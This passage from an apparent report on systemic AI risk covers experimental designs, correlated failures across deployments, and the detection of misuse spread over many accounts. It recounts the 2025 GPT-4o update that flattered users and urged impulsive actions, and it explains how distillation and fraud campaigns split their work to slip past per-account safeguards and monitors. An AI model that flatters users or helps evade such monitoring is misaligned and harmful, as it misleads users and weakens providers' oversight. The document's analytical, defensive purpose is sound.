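A provider could also release an update to half of its deployers, chosen at random, and to the rest some months later. This reduces spillover within an application, because everyone there has the same version. The design also needs more people, because users of one application resemble each other and so each adds less information. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that experimenters still seem to apply the standard formulas to such designs, which makes their experiments too small. Suppose each deployer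 has 10,000 users and differences between deployers account for only a thousandth of the variation in an outcome. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations then takes eleven times as many users, about 1.8 million per group instead of 160,000. That is 176 deployers per group, so a provider with 5,000 deployers could run the experiment.

If a provider staggered a release by region, outsiders could run the comparison using official statistics, such as hospital admissions. These would capture outcomes that occur outside the chat. But the number of regions, rather than the number of people in them, would limit the precision. If each region's admissions rate varied by 2% for unrelated reasons, a comparison of 25 early regions with 25 late ones could usually detect only a change of 1.6% or more.

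The provider would have to choose the order of the rollout at random. A company that launched first where demand was strongest, or where regulators were most relaxed, would be comparing places that already differed. The comparison also ends once everyone has the update, so to measure a slow drift the provider would have to withhold the update from half its customers for years.

### Long-run panels

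Anyone with money for surveys can run a panel, which follows the same people over time. Most academic panels on chatbots are small, partly because companion chatbot companies share little data. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a four-week panel of 110 people who talked to a study chatbot once a week. About three-quarters of them stayed to the end.

Surveys that follow the same people for longer lose more of them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and approached them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The paper reports that sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing. It applies a statistical correction for the missing people, but such corrections rest on assumptions about why people dropped out. The harm would look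 smaller than it was if those who had become most isolated were the least likely to answer, and larger if contented users lost interest in the study.

A panel also has no random assignment unless researchers add it. Without it, a panel can show that heavy users became lonelier, but researchers need other evidence to show that the chatbot was the cause.

### Withdrawal experiments

Researchers who can't find people without AI can pay users to give it up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They asked one group to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Loneliness was 0.10 standard deviations lower in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and 0.16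 lower two weeks after the experiment ended. The 14-day group also socialized more in person. Working time, mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

This is one of the few randomised results on everyday use, and it points to a harm that no provider would see in its logs, since the conversations were mostly benign. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI. But the result is fragile, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations and found one a third that size, only just significant for the experiment itself. Lewis and Rao note that underpowered tests in general tend to exaggerate an effect when they do produce a significant result.

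More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), perhaps because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. Of those who finished in the 14-day group, 19% had broken the rules. Participants knew which group they were in. They had also all agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people most attached to it are probably missing from the study.

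Withdrawal experiments also measure the effect of one person stopping while everyone around them continues. They can't show what life would be like if nobody had AI, which is closer to what someone assessing a population-level risk wants to know. At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, an experiment with 160,000 people in each group would cost about $21 million. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used withdrawal for a different purpose, asking office workers to keep diaries during four days without language models. Such diaries can reveal where people have come to rely on the models, but not how large the effect is.

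Properly controlled trials are still possible for new, specialised products. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, in which resilience rose over time among people assigned to use it. The researchers counted everyone in their assigned group, however little they used the app, so that enthusiastic users wouldn't exaggerate its benefits. Zhao and colleagues expect experiments on new users of general-purpose chatbots to become harder as fewer people remain who have never used one.

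The need for consent limits all these designs, to different degrees. The 61 million people in the Facebook experiment took part "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*. A provider could test versions of a chatbot in the same way, and would avoid the bias of studying only volunteers. But it would be wrong to secretly assign people to a version suspected of worsening suicidal thoughts. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent and monitored participants throughout. For the most serious harms, an assessor may have to rely on changes that were not made as experiments, for example by comparing the months before and after a fix.

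### When a significant result is unimportant or false

A provider comparing two versions, with 25 million people in each group, would find almost any difference statistically significant, which means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. How much the difference matters depends on the outcome and the number of people affected. A change of 0.04 percentage points across 50 million users is 20,000 people, which would be trivial if they clicked a different button but disastrous if they attempted suicide. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the overall fall in loneliness was significant at the one-in-10,000 level, but the coefficient was only 0.02, and without a comparison group, the fall might have had nothing to do with the chatbot.

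The provider or a regulator needs to decide in advance how large an effect would be unacceptable. Suppose the limit is a change of 0.1 percentage points in a 50% rate. To show that a model stays within it, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 0.1 points. If the true effect is zero, this takes about 4 million people per group, as many as it takes to detect a change of that size. Small flaws in the data also matter at this scale. If one version crashed slightly more often and a few frustrated users left, the difference between the remaining groups could exceed the limit even if nobody's opinion had changed.

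Testing many outcomes creates false alarms. A provider that checks 20 harmless outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. If it checks them every month in each of 50 countries, it should expect about 50 false alarms a month. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) examined 819 advertising experiments, each with between 300 and 4,507 survey responses. It found 99 significant results at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce about 82. Anyone who had declared those 99 campaigns effective could have been wrong about more than 80% of them.

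One remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a cut-off meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass below a chosen level, here 10%. Only 27 experiments passed, so the researchers analysed all the experiments together instead of searching for individual successes. But a stricter cut-off makes real effects harder to find. If 5,000 deployers each ran one test and a regulator wanted only a 5% chance of any false alarm among them, every test would need about three and a half times as many people to detect the same effect.

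A provider can also repeat a test that gave a suspicious result on a new random group of users. A false alarm has only about a one in 40 chance of recurring in the same direction, and a provider with millions of users has enough people to run the second test. Repeating the test wouldn't help a deployer with 10,000 users, because the second test would almost always miss a real effect of 0.1 points too.

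## When do many applications fail together?

Even a precise measurement of average harm can miss correlated failures. These usually have a common cause, such as a faulty update that makes many otherwise separate systems fail. AI deployments can share a model, a cloud host or the network that connects the host to its users. Even different models may share much of their training text.

### How correlation changes the total

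Suppose there are n deployments, and each has a probability p of failing on a given day. The average number of failures a day is np, however the deployments are connected. The spread around that average depends on r, the correlation between the failures of any two deployments, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same days. The variance of the daily number of failures is:

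np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent deployments. The bracket accounts for pairs of deployments. Each deployment has n − 1 others that may fail with it, and each of those adds r times the deployment's own variance. With 10,000 deployments there are about 50 million pairs, so even a very small r can account for most of the variance.

If n = 10,000 and p = 0.001, the average is 10 failures a day. When r = 0, the variance is about 10 and the standard deviation about 3, so most days have between 4 and 16 failures. When r = 0.01, the average is still 10, but the variance is about 101 times larger, at about 1,009, and the standard deviation is about 32.

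The daily number of failures also becomes more predictable as deployments multiply if the failures are independent, but not if they are correlated. With a million deployments and r = 0, the average is 1,000 failures a day and the standard deviation is 32, or 3% of the average. With r = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160, more than three times the average, which is the same ratio as with 10,000 deployments.

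Together, p and r don't determine how bad the worst day could be. Suppose five of 10,000 deployments fail independently on an ordinary day, and on one day in 40 a shared fault stops another 200. The average is 10 failures a day, and r is about 0.01. Now suppose about ten fail independently on an ordinary day, and on one day in 100,000, or once in about 270 years, a shared fault stops all 10,000. The average and r are about the same as before.

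A deployer can't work out r from its own records, because with p = 0.001 it will have a failure about once every three years in every one of these cases, and its records don't show who else failed that day. Two deployers who combined their records would learn little more, since they would fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years if they were independent and about once in 250 years if r were 0.01. Someone who counted failures across all 10,000 deployments would probably notice the one-in-40 pattern within a few months. But no count would reveal the one-in-100,000 pattern before it happened, so to anticipate it an assessor has to find out which deployments depend on the same component.

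### One update and two outages

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

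The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

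The episode shows how quickly one change can alter a model's behaviour for a huge number of people, but not how many of them were harmed. It involved a single application that OpenAI runs itself, so the company could see all the early feedback, and OpenAI took two days to conclude that something was wrong. If the same change had reached 5,000 deployers, each would have seen only its own complaints.

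Outages are easier to notice, but their causes can lie outside both the model and the application. On 18 November 2025, the network of Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a fifth of the world's websites, began to fail. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in a database's permissions, which doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection system used. The outage lasted about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Because it affected both ChatGPT and Claude, a user who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

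On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Downdetector, which collects users' fault reports, received more than 340,000 about ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations: a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, and an outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis, which also affected other companies that use the centre. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

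The three outages could have overlapped by coincidence. If each service were down 0.5% of the time, for an hour at a time and independently of the others, all three would be down together about once in 300 years. But outages probably cluster at busy times of day, which makes an overlap more likely. A shared supplier could also explain the overlap, or users who left one failed service could have overloaded another.

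Security weaknesses can be a common cause too, because an attack that works against one deployment of a model may work against many others.

### When every system fails the same person

Systems can also fail for the same people, even if they fail on different days. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies hiring from ten great candidates. If all three wrongly reject the same two, each company has an error rate of 20% and two people get no offers. If each wrongly rejects a different pair, the error rates are the same but everyone gets an offer.

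In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) define systemic failure as a person getting a bad outcome from every decision-maker. They measure how far it exceeds chance by dividing its observed rate by the rate that independent errors would produce. In the hiring example, independent errors would leave 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of candidates without an offer. If the companies all reject the same two people, the rate is 20%, or 25 times as high.

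Toups and colleagues applied this comparison to commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken commands, the systems of Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misunderstood 2.7% of the recordings, but they misunderstood 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, the systems failed together more often than independent errors would predict. When one company improved its system, only about 10% of the improvements involved cases that both rivals had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved.

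Some recordings are harder to understand than others, so these comparisons don't prove that shared components cause the shared failures. Toups and colleagues argue against difficulty as the explanation, because they easily labelled a random sample of facial images that all three systems had misread. But in a separate test on skin images, dermatologists agreed with each other, whether right or wrong, even more than the AI models did. Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared components directly and found that systems with the same training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended heavily on how the developer had adapted the model to its task.

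A shared algorithm can also hurt the organisations that use it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) compare reliance on one algorithm to planting a field with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. They prove that sharing an algorithm can do damage even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

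Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time, and in both cases large mistakes are rarer than small ones.[^]

These are the error patterns of the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings. If both firms rely on their own staff, the average hire is worth 6.21. If one switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 6.38, so both have a reason to switch. Once both have switched, the average falls to 6.18, but a firm that went back to its own staff would get only 6.14.

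The shared list does worse because the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's next choice, whereas its own ranking would have given a second, independent opinion on who was best. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions on how rankings err, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own rankings but leaves both firms worse off in this way. Its advantage in accuracy can't be too large, since a perfect algorithm would give the firms the two best candidates.

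The loss in this example is less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture in such markets does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture. Even when the loss in total welfare is small, the few people whom every firm rejects can lose a lot.

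### How often different models make the same mistake

Monoculture would matter less if models from different companies made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public sets of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first set, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

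Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often in both sets. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Providers that compete to build the most accurate model may therefore end up with models that make the same mistakes.

Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may be more likely to choose those. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. The agreement rate also differs from r in the variance formula because it covers only the questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happens.

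More recent results are consistent with this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

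Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how far the models share flaws, because two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance make the same error whatever happens. Spiro found no sign that people on the forecasting site Metaculus had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. But his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and the Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were much less accurate than they were.

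*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. By the variance formula, averaging the answers of 30 such models is equivalent to averaging 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, independent ones. Adding more models would never raise this number above 1.7. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

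*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found something similar when it used one model to check another's verdicts. A model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The experiment was small, but it is another reason not to assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

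### What a second vendor is worth

Suppose a deployer has a second model check the first, and each is wrong in about 5% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the correlation between their errors were 0.6, both would be wrong in about 3.1%. The second model would still catch more than a third of the first model's errors, but a safety argument that assumed independence would understate the remaining risk by a factor of about 12.

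Using several providers limits the effect of a bad update, which normally reaches only one provider's models. Suppose five providers each supply 2,000 of the 10,000 deployments. If the correlation r between failures is 0.01 for deployments with the same provider and zero for the rest, the standard deviation of daily failures falls from 32 to about 14. If r is 0.01 for every pair, because all five providers depend on the same network company, the standard deviation stays at 32.

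Using several vendors helps an application when one can replace another, but if each does a job that the others can't, every additional vendor is one more thing that can fail. International Business Times reported that Cursor, a coding tool that runs on several providers' models, had problems during the outages of September 2026 and cited the failures of Grok and Claude.

Kim and colleagues simulated how firms' choice of AI model would affect job applicants. They had 20 models score 60 CVs for each of 30 jobs, and assumed that every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose interviewees at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none, though some of those may have been poor candidates. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

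The result changes when firms compete for people. In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the applicants the model ranked highest had many offers to choose from. Applicants who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled the chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random.

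### The case for sharing a model

Sharing a model also helps, because one provider can test it more thoroughly than thousands of deployers could test their own, and can fix it for everyone at once. OpenAI reduced much of the sycophancy late on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If thousands of companies had each trained their own sycophantic model, each would have had to find and fix the problem separately, and some would never have done so.

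Sharing may therefore lower p while raising r. Suppose 10,000 deployers could build their own models, each with a 0.2% chance of failing on a given day, or share a better one with a 0.1% chance. Separate models would cause about 7,300 failures a year and the shared model about 3,650. But if the shared model followed the one-in-40 pattern, about nine days a year would have some 205 failures each, while the separate models would almost never cause more than 40 in a day. Sharing is better if each failure does the same damage whenever it occurs. Separate models could be better if the services that handle the failures can manage only 100 a day. However, the measurements of similar errors suggest that the separate models' failures would not be fully independent.

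The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows the same trade-off. Firms made the best hires when they used each AI company's latest model. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

A provider can fix every copy of a model at once only if it notices the fault and controls the copies, so it can't repair a model that someone has downloaded and runs on a private machine. A fix can also cause a new widespread failure because it reaches everyone at once. The Cloudflare outage, for example, began with a change to a database's permissions. OpenAI says it took a day to complete its rollback partly to avoid introducing new problems.

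Providers can limit the damage by releasing a change in stages. If a provider updates 500 of 10,000 deployments first and finds the fault there, the other 9,500 never receive it. OpenAI had tried its April update on a small group of users, but it was checking whether they liked the model, and they did. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a release and hold back a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user trials look good.

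## Why can misuse spread over many accounts go unnoticed?

Deliberate misuse may not show up in a count of failures, as a shared fault eventually does, because the model does what the user asks and nothing breaks. The simplest safeguards apply to one conversation or one account. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, might block a request for malware, and a usage limit might stop an account that sends too many requests. Neither catches distributed misuse, where each part of the harmful work looks harmless.

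Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and an innocent account has a one in a million chance of sending a certain unusual prompt in a given week. The provider would expect about ten accounts to send it. If 500 do, coincidence can't explain it, but a reviewer who looked at any one account would see only a single harmless prompt and have no reason to act. The high count doesn't reveal the cause, because the 500 accounts may belong to one spammer or to 500 people who copied the prompt from the same online tutorial.

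### Three cases from Anthropic's consumer chatbot

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations, and reports three kinds of coordinated abuse found with it. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, but none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff with permission to read flagged conversations investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together to produce spam, and removed them.

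In one case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke a rule, but Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation. It removed these because they were coordinated. Leniency towards a first offence makes sense for individuals, but it can let someone with many accounts break a rule once on each without losing any of them.

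In the remaining case, the owners of several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude. The conversations may have been ordinary, since the violation was in who was using the accounts.

Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught several misuse attempts that a search for identical text would have missed. But it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it can't catch a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove a kind of abuse is absent and might miss misuse spread across different models.

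### Thousands of accounts, a few requests each

The largest published cases concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

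Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt used in such misuse asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, a request any business might send. The pattern became clear when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Investigators also compared network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

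Later campaigns differed widely in how much each account did. The averages in the table are simple divisions of the published totals.

| Campaign | Source | Accounts | Requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day in 2026 | Anthropic | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 |
| Moonshot AI, over ten days | Anthropic | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |
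| Extraction of hidden reasoning, 24–25 July 2026 | OpenAI | More than 4,000 | 16,000 | About 2 |

The Alibaba and Moonshot figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A limit of 100 requests a day would have hindered the Alibaba campaign, but it would also have hindered developers whose coding tools legitimately send hundreds. It would have had almost no effect on the other two campaigns.

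The July campaign tried to obtain the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer, which the company withholds from users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at a low volume on 1 July. After the spike on 24 and 25 July, investigators searched for related prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, almost four times as many as they had started with. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July.

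Finding a pattern is easier than proving who is behind it. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the operators were a single actor. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI holds the logs.

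Attribution matters because banning individual accounts achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

These cases may also give a lopsided picture of distributed misuse. Distillation threatens providers' own business, so they have a stronger commercial reason to look for it than for misuse that harms only other people.

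### What each party could have seen

In April 2026, Anthropic uncovered a fraud by a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, where users paid to send messages, supposedly to other people. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas, and the rest belonged to paid workers. Claude generated most of the personas' conversation. In two weeks, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

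The studio committing the fraud was also the deployer, so no one else could see the whole operation. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any single exchange.

| Party | What it could see | What it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The studio (deployer) | The personas, the payments, and which users had become suspicious | Nothing important |
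| Anthropic | The personas' instructions and conversations | Payments and the paid workers' side of the business |
| Provider of a smaller model | Requests for short reply suggestions, ratings of faces, and checks on photos and voices | The personas' conversations |
| Provider of an image model | Requests to edit profile pictures | Everything the profiles were for |
| App stores | The apps as the studio presented them for review | Features that the studio hid during review |
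| A user | Their own chats and charges | That most of the other profiles were not people |

Anthropic says it often catches accounts like these through its general checks for account abuse, because most of them come through networks that resell access. It shared what it found with the other AI companies, Apple and Google. Without that information, the image provider would probably have seen only someone editing portraits.

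An honest deployer can also have evidence of misuse. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use a model, and used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner could notice requests on its bill that its staff never made, but to the provider the same requests would appear to come from a paying customer in good standing.

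Other campaigns have divided their work between providers in similar ways. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 fabricated news stories and 1,500 image prompts. Anthropic thinks the prompts probably went to another company's model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a Russian group used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for a different company's video model. In such cases the text provider may never see the finished propaganda, and the image provider may see nothing political.

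### How companies share signals

Companies sometimes share information about misuse directly. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform, and Anthropic then found and removed an account that was writing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had reached anyone outside a network of fake accounts and local influencers. A tip can thus expose a campaign while it is still small, though a small campaign might have failed anyway.

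The most formal information-sharing arrangement among AI developers is that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information on weaknesses in models, threats, and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* mentions chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats in particular.

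The agreement is voluntary and has a narrower scope than its name suggests. In slides hosted by the US standards agency NIST, the Frontier Model Forum defines threats as those aimed at gaining unauthorised access to models or manipulating them. OpenAI's July campaign fits that definition, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company shared its findings with the Forum and with government channels. A dating scam or a batch of fake political posts doesn't obviously fit. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are not members, so the Forum loses sight of a campaign that moves to their models. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information.

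Banks have more settled arrangements than AI providers for sharing warnings about customers. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions that notify the Treasury exchange information about suspected money laundering, including the proceeds of fraud, and protects them from liability if they follow its rules. In Britain, members of the non-profit Cifas record cases of fraud in a shared database and check new applicants against it. These systems work partly because banks have to verify who their customers are, so one bank can match another's warning to the same person. An AI provider may know little more about a user than an email address and a payment card, which may be stolen. Anthropic can now require accounts that show signs of abuse to prove their identity. This would make its warnings more useful to others, but it would also make its service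 less private.

### The cost of looking wider

Looking for patterns across accounts will also flag innocent people. Suppose 15,000 of 10 million accounts belong to a campaign, and a matching method finds 90% of them but also flags one innocent account in 1,000. It will flag 13,500 accounts correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so more than four in ten flagged accounts are innocent. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes would take staff about 3,900 hours.

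Requiring a match on a second signal would help a great deal if the signals were independent. If about 10,000 accounts were wrongly flagged and one in 100 of them also shared a network address with the campaign, about 100 would remain. But signals tend to occur together among innocent users too. Thirty students with the same assignment may send nearly identical prompts from the same school network on the evening before the deadline. They would match on wording, network and timing, just as a fraud ring would.

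Tamkin and colleagues compared the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate rating of how worrying the conversations were. The classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, asked programming questions related to security, or discussed the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also missed a lot, flagging only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A provider could lower the threshold to catch more of these conversations, but would then flag more job applicants and programmers.

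For this reason, Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's clusters alone, at least when Tamkin and colleagues were writing. Human review reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them, and a person who loses an account may struggle to learn why. *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản vì lý do gì?*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, describes a security researcher whose ChatGPT account OpenAI disabled for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had published work on taking control of a Samsung television but denied using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit weaknesses. OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the ban, so it is unclear who was right. All three providers in the article let users appeal, but none has published a standard time limit for a decision.

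Counting appeals would not reveal how many bans are wrong, because guilty users appeal too and some innocent users switch to a competitor instead. If providers exchanged lists of banned users, one company's mistake could shut a person out of several services.

Searching more widely also means monitoring more people who have done nothing wrong. In ordinary studies of usage, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts and removes summaries that contain private details. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic switches off these protections in safety investigations, because staff need to trace a pattern back to particular accounts, and lets only a few authorised people see the results. Before the 2024 US elections, the company used Claude to pick out a sample of conversations about American politics and voting, then looked for abuse among them. Many were harmless, such as requests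 to explain the political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning that broke its rules, such as writing campaign material.

Investigators can end up reading the conversations of people who never chose the provider's product. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, including internal code and working passwords from major Chinese companies. The engineer who entered them thought the requests were going to Moonshot's model, Kimi.

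## What did bank supervisors learn about risks no single bank could see?

Bank supervisors have worked for decades on risks that arise between companies. In 2000, most still examined banks mainly one at a time, checking that each had enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything). A supervisor could pass every bank in the country and still miss a danger they all shared, just as 5,000 deployers could each write a sound safety case while nobody assessed the combined risk.

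### From single banks to the whole system

Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, addressed an audience of supervisors in September 2000. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) distinguished two aims of supervision. Microprudential supervision tries to make each institution unlikely to fail, while macroprudential supervision tries to limit the cost to the economy when a large part of the financial system gets into trouble.

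Crockett argued against the belief that the system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. He thought stability doesn't require keeping every bank sound, because an economy can cope with the occasional bank failure, and protecting every bank weakens market discipline. He also thought that keeping each bank sound isn't enough, because banks can protect themselves in ways that damage each other.

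His colleague Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, compared the banks in an economy to the securities in an investor's portfolio. A microprudential supervisor worries equally about a heavy loss on each security, and the risk of the whole portfolio follows from those separate judgments. A macroprudential supervisor first decides how large a loss on the whole portfolio would be acceptable, then sets the rules for each bank according to how much it adds to that risk. The deployers' safety cases in the earlier example follow the microprudential approach, with no limit on the total risk.

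The idea spread slowly. According to BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004), the available indicators were only figures on individual institutions "grossed up" to the size of the system, with no information about how market participants affect one another. In *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* (2006), Knight welcomed the progress since Crockett's speech but still saw analytical, institutional and political hurdles.

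Before the 2008 crisis, banks had pooled risky American home loans and divided the pools into slices, some of which would take losses before others. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that banks kept the safest-ranked and riskiest slices, for which their risk models were extremely poor. Nobody had an overview of the total market for such products. In 2009, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the macroprudential approach, and governments set up bodies to apply it, such as the European Systemic Risk Board and the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States. Borio (2014), in *Macroprudential frameworks*, still called the measures "very much work in progress".

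### How prudent banks can ruin each other

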